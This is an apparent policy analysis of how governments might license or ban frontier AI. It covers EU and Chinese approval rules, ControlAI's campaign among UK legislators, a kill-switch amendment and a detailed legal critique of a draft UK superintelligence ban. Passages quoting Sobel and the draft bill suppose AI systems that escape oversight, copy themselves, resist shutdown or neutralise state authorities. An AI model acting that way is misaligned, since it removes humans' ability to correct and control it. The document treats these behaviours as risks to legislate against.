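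Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a developer to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can intervene, but a developer that has met its duties can release a model without seeking anyone's approval. The model then stays on the market unless the Commission acts. The early notice may let officials prepare before a release, but it gives them no right to stop a training run.

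The European Parliament can block changes to the compute threshold used to decide which models face the strictest duties, but it has no vote on individual models. When the Commission changes the threshold, the change takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. This resembles Britain's negative procedure, except that the elected chamber can block the change without the government's support.

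### China's approval gate

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven government agencies wrote them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Article 17 applies to services offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which is broad enough to include general-purpose chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator.

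In practice, "filing" means getting approval, though the word suggests only a duty to notify. Provincial and national officials review the provider's assessment and can test the service, and the provider may launch it only after officials have registered it. The Measures don't grant approval by default, so the service stays offline if officials do nothing. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, takes no part in these decisions.

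The Chinese system also has a pass mark, which the Blumenthal-Hawley framework lacked. TC260-003, a technical standard from 2024, requires providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and models to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Many of the questions concern political content, discrimination and other unlawful material. A model could pass the test and still be able to help with a cyberattack or resist human control.

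The approval requirement applies only to public launches within mainland China. Companies don't need approval to train models, use them internally or offer services exclusively abroad. The Measures don't mention the publication of model weights, which is a large gap if the aim is to prevent irreversible releases. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the requirement has not kept generative AI services off the market.

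### The argument from competition with China

The Trump administration's main objection to compulsory approval is that the United States would lose its lead in AI. The June order attributes American success partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists continued global leadership among its aims. The reasoning is that Chinese developers would keep working while American ones waited for permission, and that the country with the best models would gain military and economic power over the other. The order also says that rapid deployment helps the country defend its computer systems.

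Supporters of approval can reply that China already requires companies to get permission before a public launch and has remained a serious competitor, so a country can have both an approval requirement and a strong AI industry. Other approval requirements could be harder to meet, however. China doesn't require approval for training, and it mainly tests the content models produce, which is much easier than proving that a model can't cause a catastrophe.

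The harm from delay also depends on whether developers need approval before training a model or before releasing it. If the law covers only release, the developer loses sales while it waits, but it can still share the model with the armed forces or use it for further research, so the country keeps the capability. Requiring approval before training could delay the capability itself, so the administration's argument is much stronger against Sanders and Casar's pause than against a licence for deployment.

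If Trump is right that the United States is far ahead of China, a review of a few weeks would reduce that lead only slightly. His order already allows for the government needing up to 30 days with a model under voluntary review, and a compulsory review of the same length would take no longer. But officials could then reject the model, or demand more evidence and let the deadline slip. Companies therefore have more reason to fear an approval law with no deadline than one that requires officials to decide within a month.

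Some licence conditions could even protect the US lead. A Chinese developer that steals an American model's weights, or downloads them after an open release, gets the benefit of an expensive training run for almost nothing. The June order makes it US policy to protect American technology from theft by adversaries, but the testing framework is voluntary for developers. A licensing law could require strong security before training begins, as the Center for AI Policy's draft did.

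## ControlAI's campaign among parliamentarians

Britain has no approval law for frontier AI either. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding requirements for developers of the most advanced models, but TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) reported in December 2025 that no draft bill had appeared. ControlAI, a non-profit whose backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has responded by trying to persuade individual legislators. About 125 have signed its public statement, but the statement asks for less than the ban on superintelligence that the group now wants, so the signature count is a poor measure of how many legislators support a ban.

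### How the group recruits supporters

ControlAI's staff write to politicians they have never met to ask for a meeting. In the meeting, they explain why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask the politician to sign a statement that the group publishes with supporters' names and photographs. They hope some signatories will speak in debates, propose amendments or introduce a bill.

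The meetings began in December 2024, according to an Effective Altruism Forum evaluation by lgonza and a co-author (2026). ControlAI says they began in November. About three of the group's 9 to 15 employees did this work. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the Prime Minister's office.

The group also offers online tools that help people write to their representatives. About a quarter of its 200,000 email subscribers live in the UK, and they have sent more than 10,000 messages. According to the evaluation, those messages led to only 5 to 10 signatures, so nearly all the rest came from staff approaching parliamentarians themselves.

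The number of supporters passed 100 by December 2025 and reached 125 on 5 May 2026. Of those, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The page with ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists slightly fewer names, 120, but allows an exact breakdown:

| Legislature | Supporters named |
|---|---|
| House of Commons | 44 |
| House of Lords | 44, including two bishops |
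| Scottish Parliament | 16 |
| Welsh Parliament | 9 |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 |

The 44 MPs are just under 7% of the House of Commons. The devolved members can draw attention to the issue but cannot vote on bills at Westminster. The supporters come from all the main British political traditions and include Viscount Camrose, a Conservative who was the country's first AI minister, and Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary.

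### What the supporters signed

The statement has three short paragraphs. In the first, signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories don't have to say how likely they think extinction is. In the second, they contrast specialised AI, which helps science and public services, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they ask the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

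A parliamentarian can sign the statement without supporting a prohibition. Its second paragraph suggests one, because anyone who thinks superintelligence would always endanger the country has little reason to license it. But "binding regulation" could also mean compulsory testing, licences from an agency, or a minister's power to block a release. The statement doesn't define superintelligence, set a threshold for the most powerful systems, or ask for a parliamentary vote before anyone builds such a system.

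Signatories have called for different things. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, went well beyond the statement in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, urging Britain to lead an international pause. Camrose wanted off-switches, retraining mechanisms and independent oversight for systems that pose existential risks, measures that a licensing law could provide. Baroness Berger, another Labour peer, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would include official recognition of superintelligence as a threat and serious investment in Britain's own AI industry.

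Ahmed described the whole campaign as a demand for that recognition, although the statement is a request to the government for regulation. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who has done most to turn the group's ideas into parliamentary proposals, described it more accurately in his PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He wrote that more than 125 parliamentarians supported ControlAI's call for binding regulation, and presented the ban as his own bill.

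A letter of 11 September 2026 is better evidence of support for a ban. In it, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, as well as some people who are not on ControlAI's list, such as the broadcaster Baroness Benjamin. The government replied that it did not support the bill.

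### How the campaign compares with others

The evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum is the most detailed study of the campaign, but it isn't independent. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied some of the data and could comment on a draft. The authors disclosed this conflict of interest and invited criticism.

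They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for their variety, on speed of recruitment, staff numbers and advantages at launch. They concluded that ControlAI's work was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. However, their headline figure for ControlAI adds together MPs, peers and devolved members, while two of the strongest comparators counted only MPs. The comparison looks different when it includes MPs alone:

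| Campaign | MPs who gave support | Period | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 47 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5½ years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3½ years | About 118 |

By this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. The comparison is still rough because the campaigns asked MPs for different things. MPs supported the Big Ask by signing a parliamentary motion, which is easy for them to do. Zero Hour asked them to back a particular bill, which is a greater commitment than supporting ControlAI's statement.

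The claim about efficiency is more convincing. Friends of the Earth ran the Big Ask with 120 to 150 staff and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. The People's Pledge began with experienced political insiders, and a poll before its launch found 61% support for a referendum. ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts and an issue few MPs had considered. But the evaluation gives staff numbers rather than costs and doesn't measure any effect on policy, so it can't establish its conclusion that further funding would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

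About 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters reportedly signed after a meeting. That rate is high for a cold approach, but politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. Even if all 160 meetings had been with new people, that rate would have produced only about 78 signatures, so many of the 125 signatories must have signed by email or before their meeting began, and the rate excludes them.

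A larger uncertainty is whether signatures lead to legislation. The government controls most of the time in the Commons, so ministers have more say than backbenchers over which bills pass. According to official disclosures compiled in the evaluation, the AI industry and its allies had at least 530 meetings with ministers about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. The evaluation acknowledges that this isn't a fair comparison, since ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, but it does show how little contact the campaign had with the people who could introduce a government bill.

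The Big Ask, a climate campaign, is a useful benchmark for ControlAI's campaign. The government announced a climate change bill eighteen months after the Big Ask launched, and Parliament passed it two years later. ControlAI's campaign had been running for about eighteen months when the Burnham government rejected both measures it was promoting.

### From a licensing regulator to a ban

The group's proposals have changed more than its statement has. In 2025 it wanted a licensing system much like those that Blumenthal, Hawley and the Center for AI Policy had proposed in the United States. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* set out a plan to turn the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, into an independent regulator that would issue three kinds of licence:

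| Licence | Who would need it | What the holder would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations | Present plans for reducing risk, including how to shut down a system that poses an unacceptable one |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10¹⁷ operations a second | Track their hardware and check customers' identities |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Keep the modified model within the safety rules |

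Applications that did not significantly increase a model's capabilities would receive automatic approval. The training licence is the main approval gate.

ControlAI's threshold for data centres is 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousandth of the level at which Romney's bill would have required owners to report a site. A data centre at this threshold would need more than three years at full capacity to train a model with 10²⁵ operations. Ten such sites together could do it in about 116 days, so a low threshold would help the regulator notice a developer that split a training run between them. It would also require many small operators to get a licence, because about 100 of Nvidia's H200 chips can reach 10¹⁷ operations a second in a number format common in AI training.

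Alongside the licences, the plan would have banned four things, even in models below the thresholds:

- systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks
- systems for which nobody can make a robust safety case about dangerous capabilities
- systems that escape their designated environment, or that have outside access which the regulator considers unsafe
- AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems

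Two of these bans could have stopped far more than superintelligence. Developers understood little about their systems, as Russell had told US senators, so a regulator that applied the safety-case rule literally might have had to refuse most frontier models. The ban on AI that improves other AI could also have covered ordinary distillation.

An AI Security Board would have set the thresholds and decided which capabilities required a licence. It could also have ordered companies to shut down models. The plan provides for scientific advisers to the Board but doesn't mention Parliament. MPs would have had to pass the Act that created the regulator, but after that the Board could apparently have raised the training threshold without a vote.

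It is less clear whether the Board could have relaxed the ban on superintelligence. ControlAI presented the ban as a rule for the regulator to enforce, which suggests that Parliament would have written it into the Act. But the plan left the regulator to decide what counts as surpassing human intelligence in general tasks.

In 2025 ControlAI proposed a ban on superintelligence as one part of a plan to license frontier AI in general. By 2026 the ban had become its main proposal. The group drafted the bill that Sobel introduced in September, which would prohibit superintelligence and restrict the "precursors" that could contribute to it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Neither the 2025 plan nor the 2026 bill offers a licence for superintelligence.

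After the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argued for concentrating on prohibition instead. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti wrote that slowing down would do nothing to prevent extinction, because the companies would still build superintelligence eventually. This claim is too strong if researchers could use the extra time to learn how to control such systems. A narrow ban also has the political advantage of leaving most of the AI industry alone.

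ControlAI still invites legislators to sign a statement in favour of regulation, but it now encourages citizens to ask their MPs for a law against developing superintelligence. A legislator who signed the statement in 2025 may have had the licensing plan in mind.

### Debates and the shutdown amendment

By May 2026 the campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords on superintelligence and extinction risk, according to lgonza. A committee had also approved a debate for MPs in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. These debates put members' concerns on record and require a minister to respond, but they can't change the law.

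On 18 March, Sobel tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with ControlAI's help. Seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent co-sponsored it. Eight of the 11 are on ControlAI's list of supporters, which is some evidence that the meetings lead to further action.

The text in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that three conditions were met:

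1. Something has compromised the security or operation of an important computer network.
2. The use of an AI system running in a data centre caused this or contributed to it.
3. The result poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

This power is for emergencies and would not require developers to get approval before training or deploying AI. Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament a report and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would get a vote on whether the shutdown should continue. Data centres would have to hold regular exercises and install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order. If officials closed premises to enforce these duties, the operator could ask the High Court to overturn the decision.

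ControlAI overstated what the amendment would do. Miotti said the amendment would help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligence in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. But it would cover only emergencies caused by AI systems already available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services, so a model still in training would not qualify, however dangerous it looked.

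ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* also claimed that the amendment's text could become the first legal definition of superintelligence. The words it quotes come from a list of topics for the minister's six-monthly reports. They describe AI that could compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability, "including" systems that people call superintelligent. The passage therefore treats superintelligence as one example of a broader category, and it would not have restricted any system.

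MPs considered the bill on 16 June but did not vote on Sobel's amendment. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the House voted down three other amendments, then passed the bill at its final Commons stage without a vote. The votes therefore don't show how many MPs would have supported the shutdown power.

Sobel then encouraged the House of Lords to pursue the idea. In early September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had signed ControlAI's statement, tabled a similar amendment, arguing that the government lacked a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. The government rejected the proposal on 11 September, the same date as the letter about Sobel's bill. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".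 The spokesperson added that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere.

That objection to relying on the power is fair when the model is hosted abroad. It is weaker in the case Sobel had in mind, where a system running in a British data centre is causing the damage. A shutdown could interrupt that attack, even if the attacker later restarted it in another country.

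On 19 October, the government proposed its own AI measure, an amendment that Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said would help officials understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted it as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A power to inspect and test would not in itself require companies to get approval before training or deploying AI.

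ControlAI's campaign may have contributed to this change, but the summer's breaches by AI agents gave ministers a strong reason to act even without it. The bill was still before Parliament on 16 November, when *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reported that a major vote was eight days away.

### Work with legislators in other countries

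ControlAI has used the same method in Canada, the United States and Germany. In Canada, one employee met 100 legislators in about nine months. According to the evaluation, those meetings led to several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, which can put evidence in front of legislators but don't commit them to a bill. The group has since started a Canadian campaign for a ban.

In the United States, ControlAI used the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees to brief 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. ControlAI supports Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, but his interest in the subject predates its British campaign. When that campaign began, he was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to the evaluation. The evaluation also mentions briefings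 in Germany but gives no numbers or results.

Miotti wrote in September 2026 that the group had also shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. The bill would prohibit superintelligence but let companies keep developing other AI for defence and economic competition. A member of Congress who opposed the wider pause in Sanders and Casar's bill could still support ControlAI's draft.

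## The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in the House of Commons. The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence in the United Kingdom. No minister or regulator could license an exception, so only a later Act of Parliament could make these activities lawful. The bill also restricts work on less capable systems, but it leaves most decisions about them to the Home Secretary. The government does not support the bill, and it is very unlikely to become law.

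### Which text counts as the bill

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech asking the House for leave to bring in a bill. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his motion under the title "Artificial superintelligence". When MPs grant leave, they agree only that the bill may be introduced, and at that stage the sponsor needs only a title and a sentence describing its purpose. The sponsor can supply the full text later, though some never do. UK Parliament's *Freight Crime Bill*, the official page for another bill introduced this way, lists no papers.

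It is unclear whether Parliament has printed a text of Sobel's bill. Stan gives its title in Parliament as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without the word "Security". The detailed provisions are in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from May 2026. ControlAI wrote the draft with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

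Two legal summaries of the introduced bill, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* and one from Mondaq, match the May draft in outline. They also quote its definition of superintelligence, but with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". The difference is trivial, but it suggests that ControlAI edited the text before September, so it may have changed other details too, including some of the errors described below.

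### Defining superintelligence by what it can do to the state

The draft defines a superintelligent system as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities as they do their work. Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

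This definition is based on the threat a system poses to the state, whereas the performance test in Sanders and Casar's American bill compares the system with people. Under the UK draft, a model could surpass every doctor and mathematician and still be lawful if it posed no such threat, while a model good only at hacking could be illegal if it was able to defeat Britain's cyber defences.

The definition may cover more than its drafters intended, because a system need only overcome one authority. In November 2026, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions led the government to take some services offline. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools had enabled the attack, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A prosecutor could argue that a model capable of such an attack can render part of the government ineffective.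 The developer would probably win by replying that losing some services for a few days is not serious damage to national security. That argument would be much weaker if the model could shut down police communications across the country.

The definition also doesn't require the system to act on its own, so a powerful hacking tool that criminals direct at every step could count as superintelligence. Sobel's stated worry, however, is systems that nobody controls. Adding a few words to limit the definition to systems that can act without meaningful human direction would fix this.

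A jury would decide at trial whether a system met the definition, and no official would rule on it beforehand. The jury would use evidence about how the model would fare against soldiers, spies and police, much of which the state would want to keep secret. As under the American bill's danger test, whether a system met the definition could also change when a government repaired its networks.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

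A developer can't safely test whether a model could overcome the armed forces. The draft therefore also controls three kinds of "precursor", meaning things that bring superintelligence closer:

| Precursor | Meaning | What the Home Secretary must list | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | A measurable input that is essential to building superintelligence | Computing capacity designed for AI | Suppliers keep records of their customers |
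| Skill | An ability that suggests a system is getting closer to superintelligence | Hacking, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers take precautions against improving it |
| Accelerant | A research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible | Automated AI research | Pursuing it intentionally is a crime |

The bill's controls on resources are its lightest. The Home Secretary could designate suppliers of computing capacity, giving priority to those with a significant share of the national total. Each designated supplier would have to record who uses its capacity, how much they use and, as far as it knows, what for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of committing an offence under the Act.

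The draft has no compute threshold and does not limit how much computation a developer may use. ControlAI's 2025 plan would have required a licence for training above 10²⁵ operations. Under the 2026 draft, a company could train a model of any size without seeking approval if it took the required precautions and complied with the bans.

A system has a precursor skill only if it can use it "independently", which means that any human involvement is nominal, limited to supplying resources and access at the system's direction, or otherwise too slight to amount to meaningful control. A model that breaks into a network by itself after a single instruction probably qualifies, but one that suggests code to a hacker who directs each step does not.

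Automated AI research means trying to enable AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". This could include choosing hypotheses, designing training methods, generating training data or designing AI chips. A system has material autonomy if it determines or influences the aims or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Researchers could therefore keep using AI assistants as long as they approved the plan before each stage.

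A company might satisfy that condition with a token human signature. The bill guards against this in its definition of the skills, where nominal human involvement does not count, but not in its definition of automated research.

A more basic gap is that the draft sets no deadline for the Home Secretary to make the regulations that would create these lists, which must cover computing capacity, the four skills and automated AI research. The ban on superintelligence would start three months after the bill became law, but the separate ban on automated AI research would not apply to anything until the regulations were made. A minister who disliked that ban could therefore delay it by not making them. Campaigners could ask a court to order the minister to act, though that would take time.

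### The offences and penalties

Developing superintelligence would be an offence whether a person did it intentionally or recklessly. The intentional offence also covers activities designed to "facilitate" superintelligence, including any designed to materially improve a precursor skill. A company could therefore commit the most serious offence in the Act by deliberately teaching a model to hack on its own, even if the model were far short of superintelligence. It would be no defence that the work was meant to do good, that the company followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was secondary to other research.

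To prove recklessness, prosecutors would need to show a substantial risk that the activities could develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. They would also need to show that the defendant either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. This is wider than the usual meaning of recklessness in criminal law, because an executive who never thought about the risk could be guilty.

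Individuals could face life imprisonment for these offences, for intentionally deploying or operating a superintelligent system, and for intentionally pursuing an accelerant. A company's maximum fine would be £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever was greater. A court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continued.

After a conviction, the court would have to order the company to forfeit the relevant model weights, data, code and hardware. The court would then have to order them destroyed, except for items needed as evidence or for an investigation. A company whose main asset is one family of models could lose more from this than from the fine.

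Employees could also be liable. The draft treats anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offence as having committed it. To escape conviction, an engineer would have to show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known what the work might contribute to, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who honestly misunderstood the project but took no steps to check would not meet these conditions.

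The bans also bind the Crown, meaning the government itself, including the armed forces and intelligence services. A Home Secretary could not approve a secret military project to build superintelligence, even if a hostile state were close to building its own. However, the draft's enforcement part has no clause binding the Crown, and British courts presume that an Act does not bind the Crown unless it does so expressly or by clear implication. A ministry could therefore argue that inspectors had no right to enter its laboratory and that no court could fine it.

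### Where Parliament would decide

The ban on superintelligence is a statutory prohibition. Its definition is in the Act, and the Home Secretary would have no power to change it or to exempt anyone. Parliament's part in the other decisions varies:

| Decision | Who makes it | Parliament's part | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit superintelligence | Parliament | Pass a new Act | The ban continues |
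| Make the required first lists of precursors | Home Secretary | May annul | The lists do not exist |
| Add a skill | Home Secretary | Must approve | The list stays the same |
| Add an accelerant | Home Secretary | Must approve, if a court corrects an error in the draft | The list stays the same |
| Set the precautions developers must take | Home Secretary | May annul | No precautions apply |
| Renew an emergency direction | Home Secretary | Receives a statement | The direction ends within six months |

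The affirmative procedure matters most for accelerants. When the Home Secretary adds one, work that was lawful becomes a crime with a possible life sentence, so there is a strong case for making MPs and peers vote first. Adding a new skill has a similar effect, because deliberately improving it would then count as facilitating superintelligence.

The precautions follow the negative procedure, so they would not need Parliament's approval, although they would affect far more developers than the ban on superintelligence. They must include filtering training data, avoiding rewards for dangerous behaviour, and managing other abilities that could carry over into a precursor skill. Before setting them, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" that explains which threats the precautions address, how each one helps, and why together they are adequate but not excessive.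 The Home Secretary would have to review the assessment at least every six months.

The Home Secretary could add a computing supplier to the register without a parliamentary vote, but could remove one only with Parliament's approval under the affirmative procedure. Parliament hardly seems to need a vote on removals, which would apparently be required even for a data-centre company that had gone out of business.

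Parliament would have the least control in an emergency. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction if they reasonably believed that a model's precursor skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security. The direction could stop a company from using a model or its computers even if the company had obeyed every rule. It could last for six months, and the minister could renew it any number of times after reviewing it and giving Parliament a statement of reasons. Emergency measures in the Center for AI Policy's American draft, by contrast, would lapse after a year unless Congress extended them.

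The Home Secretary could also issue a suspension notice to a person who had broken the Act or seemed likely to, if the activity risked contributing to superintelligence. A notice would have no maximum duration and would not require a statement to Parliament. A minister who had grounds for either measure could choose the notice and avoid explaining the decision to MPs.

### A laboratory that makes a model better at hacking by accident

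Suppose a British laboratory trains a model to write software, then discovers that the model has also become much better at finding security flaws. The Home Secretary has already listed the four skills and set the precautions.

The listed precursor skill is gaining unauthorised access to computer systems independently, so a model that only finds flaws and reports them to an engineer would fall outside it. If the model also exploits the flaws in tests and breaks into a practice network without help, an expert would call this a meaningful increase in its hacking ability, which makes the improvement "material" under the draft.

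The laboratory has probably not committed the intentional offence, because it designed the training to improve programming rather than hacking. It is more exposed to a charge of recklessness, because once a developer's work has materially improved a precursor skill, the law presumes there was a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that the laboratory had failed to consider that risk properly or had unreasonably gone ahead.

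The laboratory has a good answer to the charge if it followed the precautions: it filtered attack code out of the training data, did not reward break-ins, and took steps to limit how far programming ability would carry over into hacking. This would not guarantee an acquittal, because the court must also consider whether the danger was foreseeable and whether the laboratory ignored any warnings. A laboratory that saw the test results and repeated the same training the next week would be in a much worse position.

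Ignoring the precautions would itself be an offence unless the laboratory had a reasonable excuse. It would also be enough to establish recklessness if the lapse was closely connected with the risk and there was no evidence to the contrary. One bad test result and one missed precaution could then be nearly enough for a conviction. The laboratory's managers could be imprisoned for life, and a laboratory with a worldwide turnover of £1 billion could be fined up to £100 million, plus about £137,000 for each day the offence continued.

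The bill would require the Home Secretary to create a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution does not stop people from disclosing accidents. To be protected, they would have to show that they had taken measures to avoid committing an offence, so the scheme would mainly help careful laboratories. The Home Secretary would decide in regulations how much protection to offer.

If the bill became law on 1 January, the offences would take effect on 1 April, but the Home Secretary would have until the end of June to create the scheme. Even a careful laboratory that had an accident in May might have to choose between staying silent and giving the police evidence against itself with no promise of protection.

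The laboratory could still release the model. The draft bill bans the deployment of superintelligence, but not of a model that has only improved at a precursor skill. For systems short of superintelligence, the developer does not need approval, and release is lawful unless the Home Secretary blocks it with a direction or a notice.

### Breadth and the cost to security research

The four skills cover a lot of ordinary commercial work. Acquiring money includes independently obtaining revenue "sufficient to acquire infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources", which might describe an AI agent that runs a profitable online shop. Dangerous technology includes vehicles and robots capable of causing physical harm, so a company that trained an AI system to design delivery vans without supervision would have to argue that vans do not present a substantial risk to public safety.

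The draft contains some limits. Improvements must be material, the system must have the skill independently, and the burden of the precautions must be proportionate to the risk. But the proportionality requirement applies only to the precautions, so it would not protect someone accused of intentionally improving a skill. A developer whose work was not clearly legal or illegal would therefore have to rely on prosecutors' good sense.

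The bans would hinder computer security work the most. Companies that protect networks often attack them first, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A company that trained an AI agent to do this by itself would be deliberately improving the agent's hacking skill, and its good intentions would be no defence. The AI Security Institute could also break the law by training a model further to find out how dangerous it could become, because the bans bind the Crown.

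Supporters could reply that defenders would still be able to use existing models, build systems that find flaws without exploiting them, and train agents that work under real human direction. These options are useful, but they would leave British defenders slower than attackers abroad who let their agents work alone. An exemption for approved security research would solve the problem, but it would give whoever grants approval the kind of discretion that the bill otherwise avoids.

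The draft could also discourage developers from testing their own models, because a test that reveals a new skill helps create the legal presumption of risk. Challenge inspections reduce this incentive. Inspectors could enter a laboratory, require access to any AI system, and test it without letting the company watch or keep the detailed results. If the developer had avoided testing, it could then have no evidence that it had considered the risks the government found.

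### A ban that stops at the border

The offences apply only to activities in the United Kingdom. An activity counts as taking place there if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational work does, so a London laboratory that planned a training run and carried it out on computers in the United States might be covered. A company that moved both its researchers and its computing abroad would not be, because under the draft nobody commits an offence solely through activities carried out wholly outside the country.

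According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence research institute, Britain should begin by prohibiting superintelligence on its own soil. The commentary points out that the AI Security Institute only conducts voluntary evaluations of models and could not protect the country from a superintelligent system built inside or outside the UK. A British ban could not protect the country from a foreign system either, which limits how much safety it could provide.

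The case for acting alone therefore depends on whether Britain can persuade other governments to follow. The draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least once every six months. Britain might be more persuasive if it had already accepted the restriction. If other governments refused, the restriction would still impose costs on Britain's AI and security industries but would protect the country only from superintelligence built there.

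### Errors in the May draft

The draft contains several wrong cross-references, and at least one affects Parliament's power. Subsection (5) requires an affirmative vote on new accelerants, but it mistakenly refers to regulations made under itself instead of under subsection (4). Read literally, the requirement covers no regulations, so the general rule that regulations follow the negative procedure would apply instead. A minister could then create a new crime carrying a life sentence without a vote.

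Another error affects the punishment for ignoring the precautions. The penalty clause refers to an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection requires the Home Secretary to review the precautionary assessment. The offence is in section 13(9). The intended meaning is clear in both cases, and British courts can correct obvious slips, but judges are more cautious when a correction would make someone liable to punishment.

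MPs could correct these references quickly if the bill reached a committee. The substantive problems would take longer to fix, especially the missing deadlines for the lists and the lack of any protection for security research.

### Sobel's case and the government's refusal

Sobel told the Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". Pinsent Masons quotes him describing such a system as an entity that could improve and copy itself and resist being shut down. If someone built it in Britain, he said, it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He presented the ban as a matter of sovereignty, arguing that a country could not govern itself while it contained a force that answered to nobody.

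He had made a similar proposal the previous December in a LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). He wanted Labour's promised AI bill to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence and set up a system to monitor development and enforce the ban. Sobel later argued that his own bill would make the government reckon with the threat, and that AI safety must be part of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

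Sobel's claim about control is a good reason to forbid superintelligence while it remains true. It doesn't by itself justify life sentences for improving the four skills, because many systems with those skills would be easy to switch off. To justify those sentences, supporters must also argue that skills accumulate and that a ban on the final step would come too late. This argument is plausible for hacking and automated AI research, but less so for earning money.

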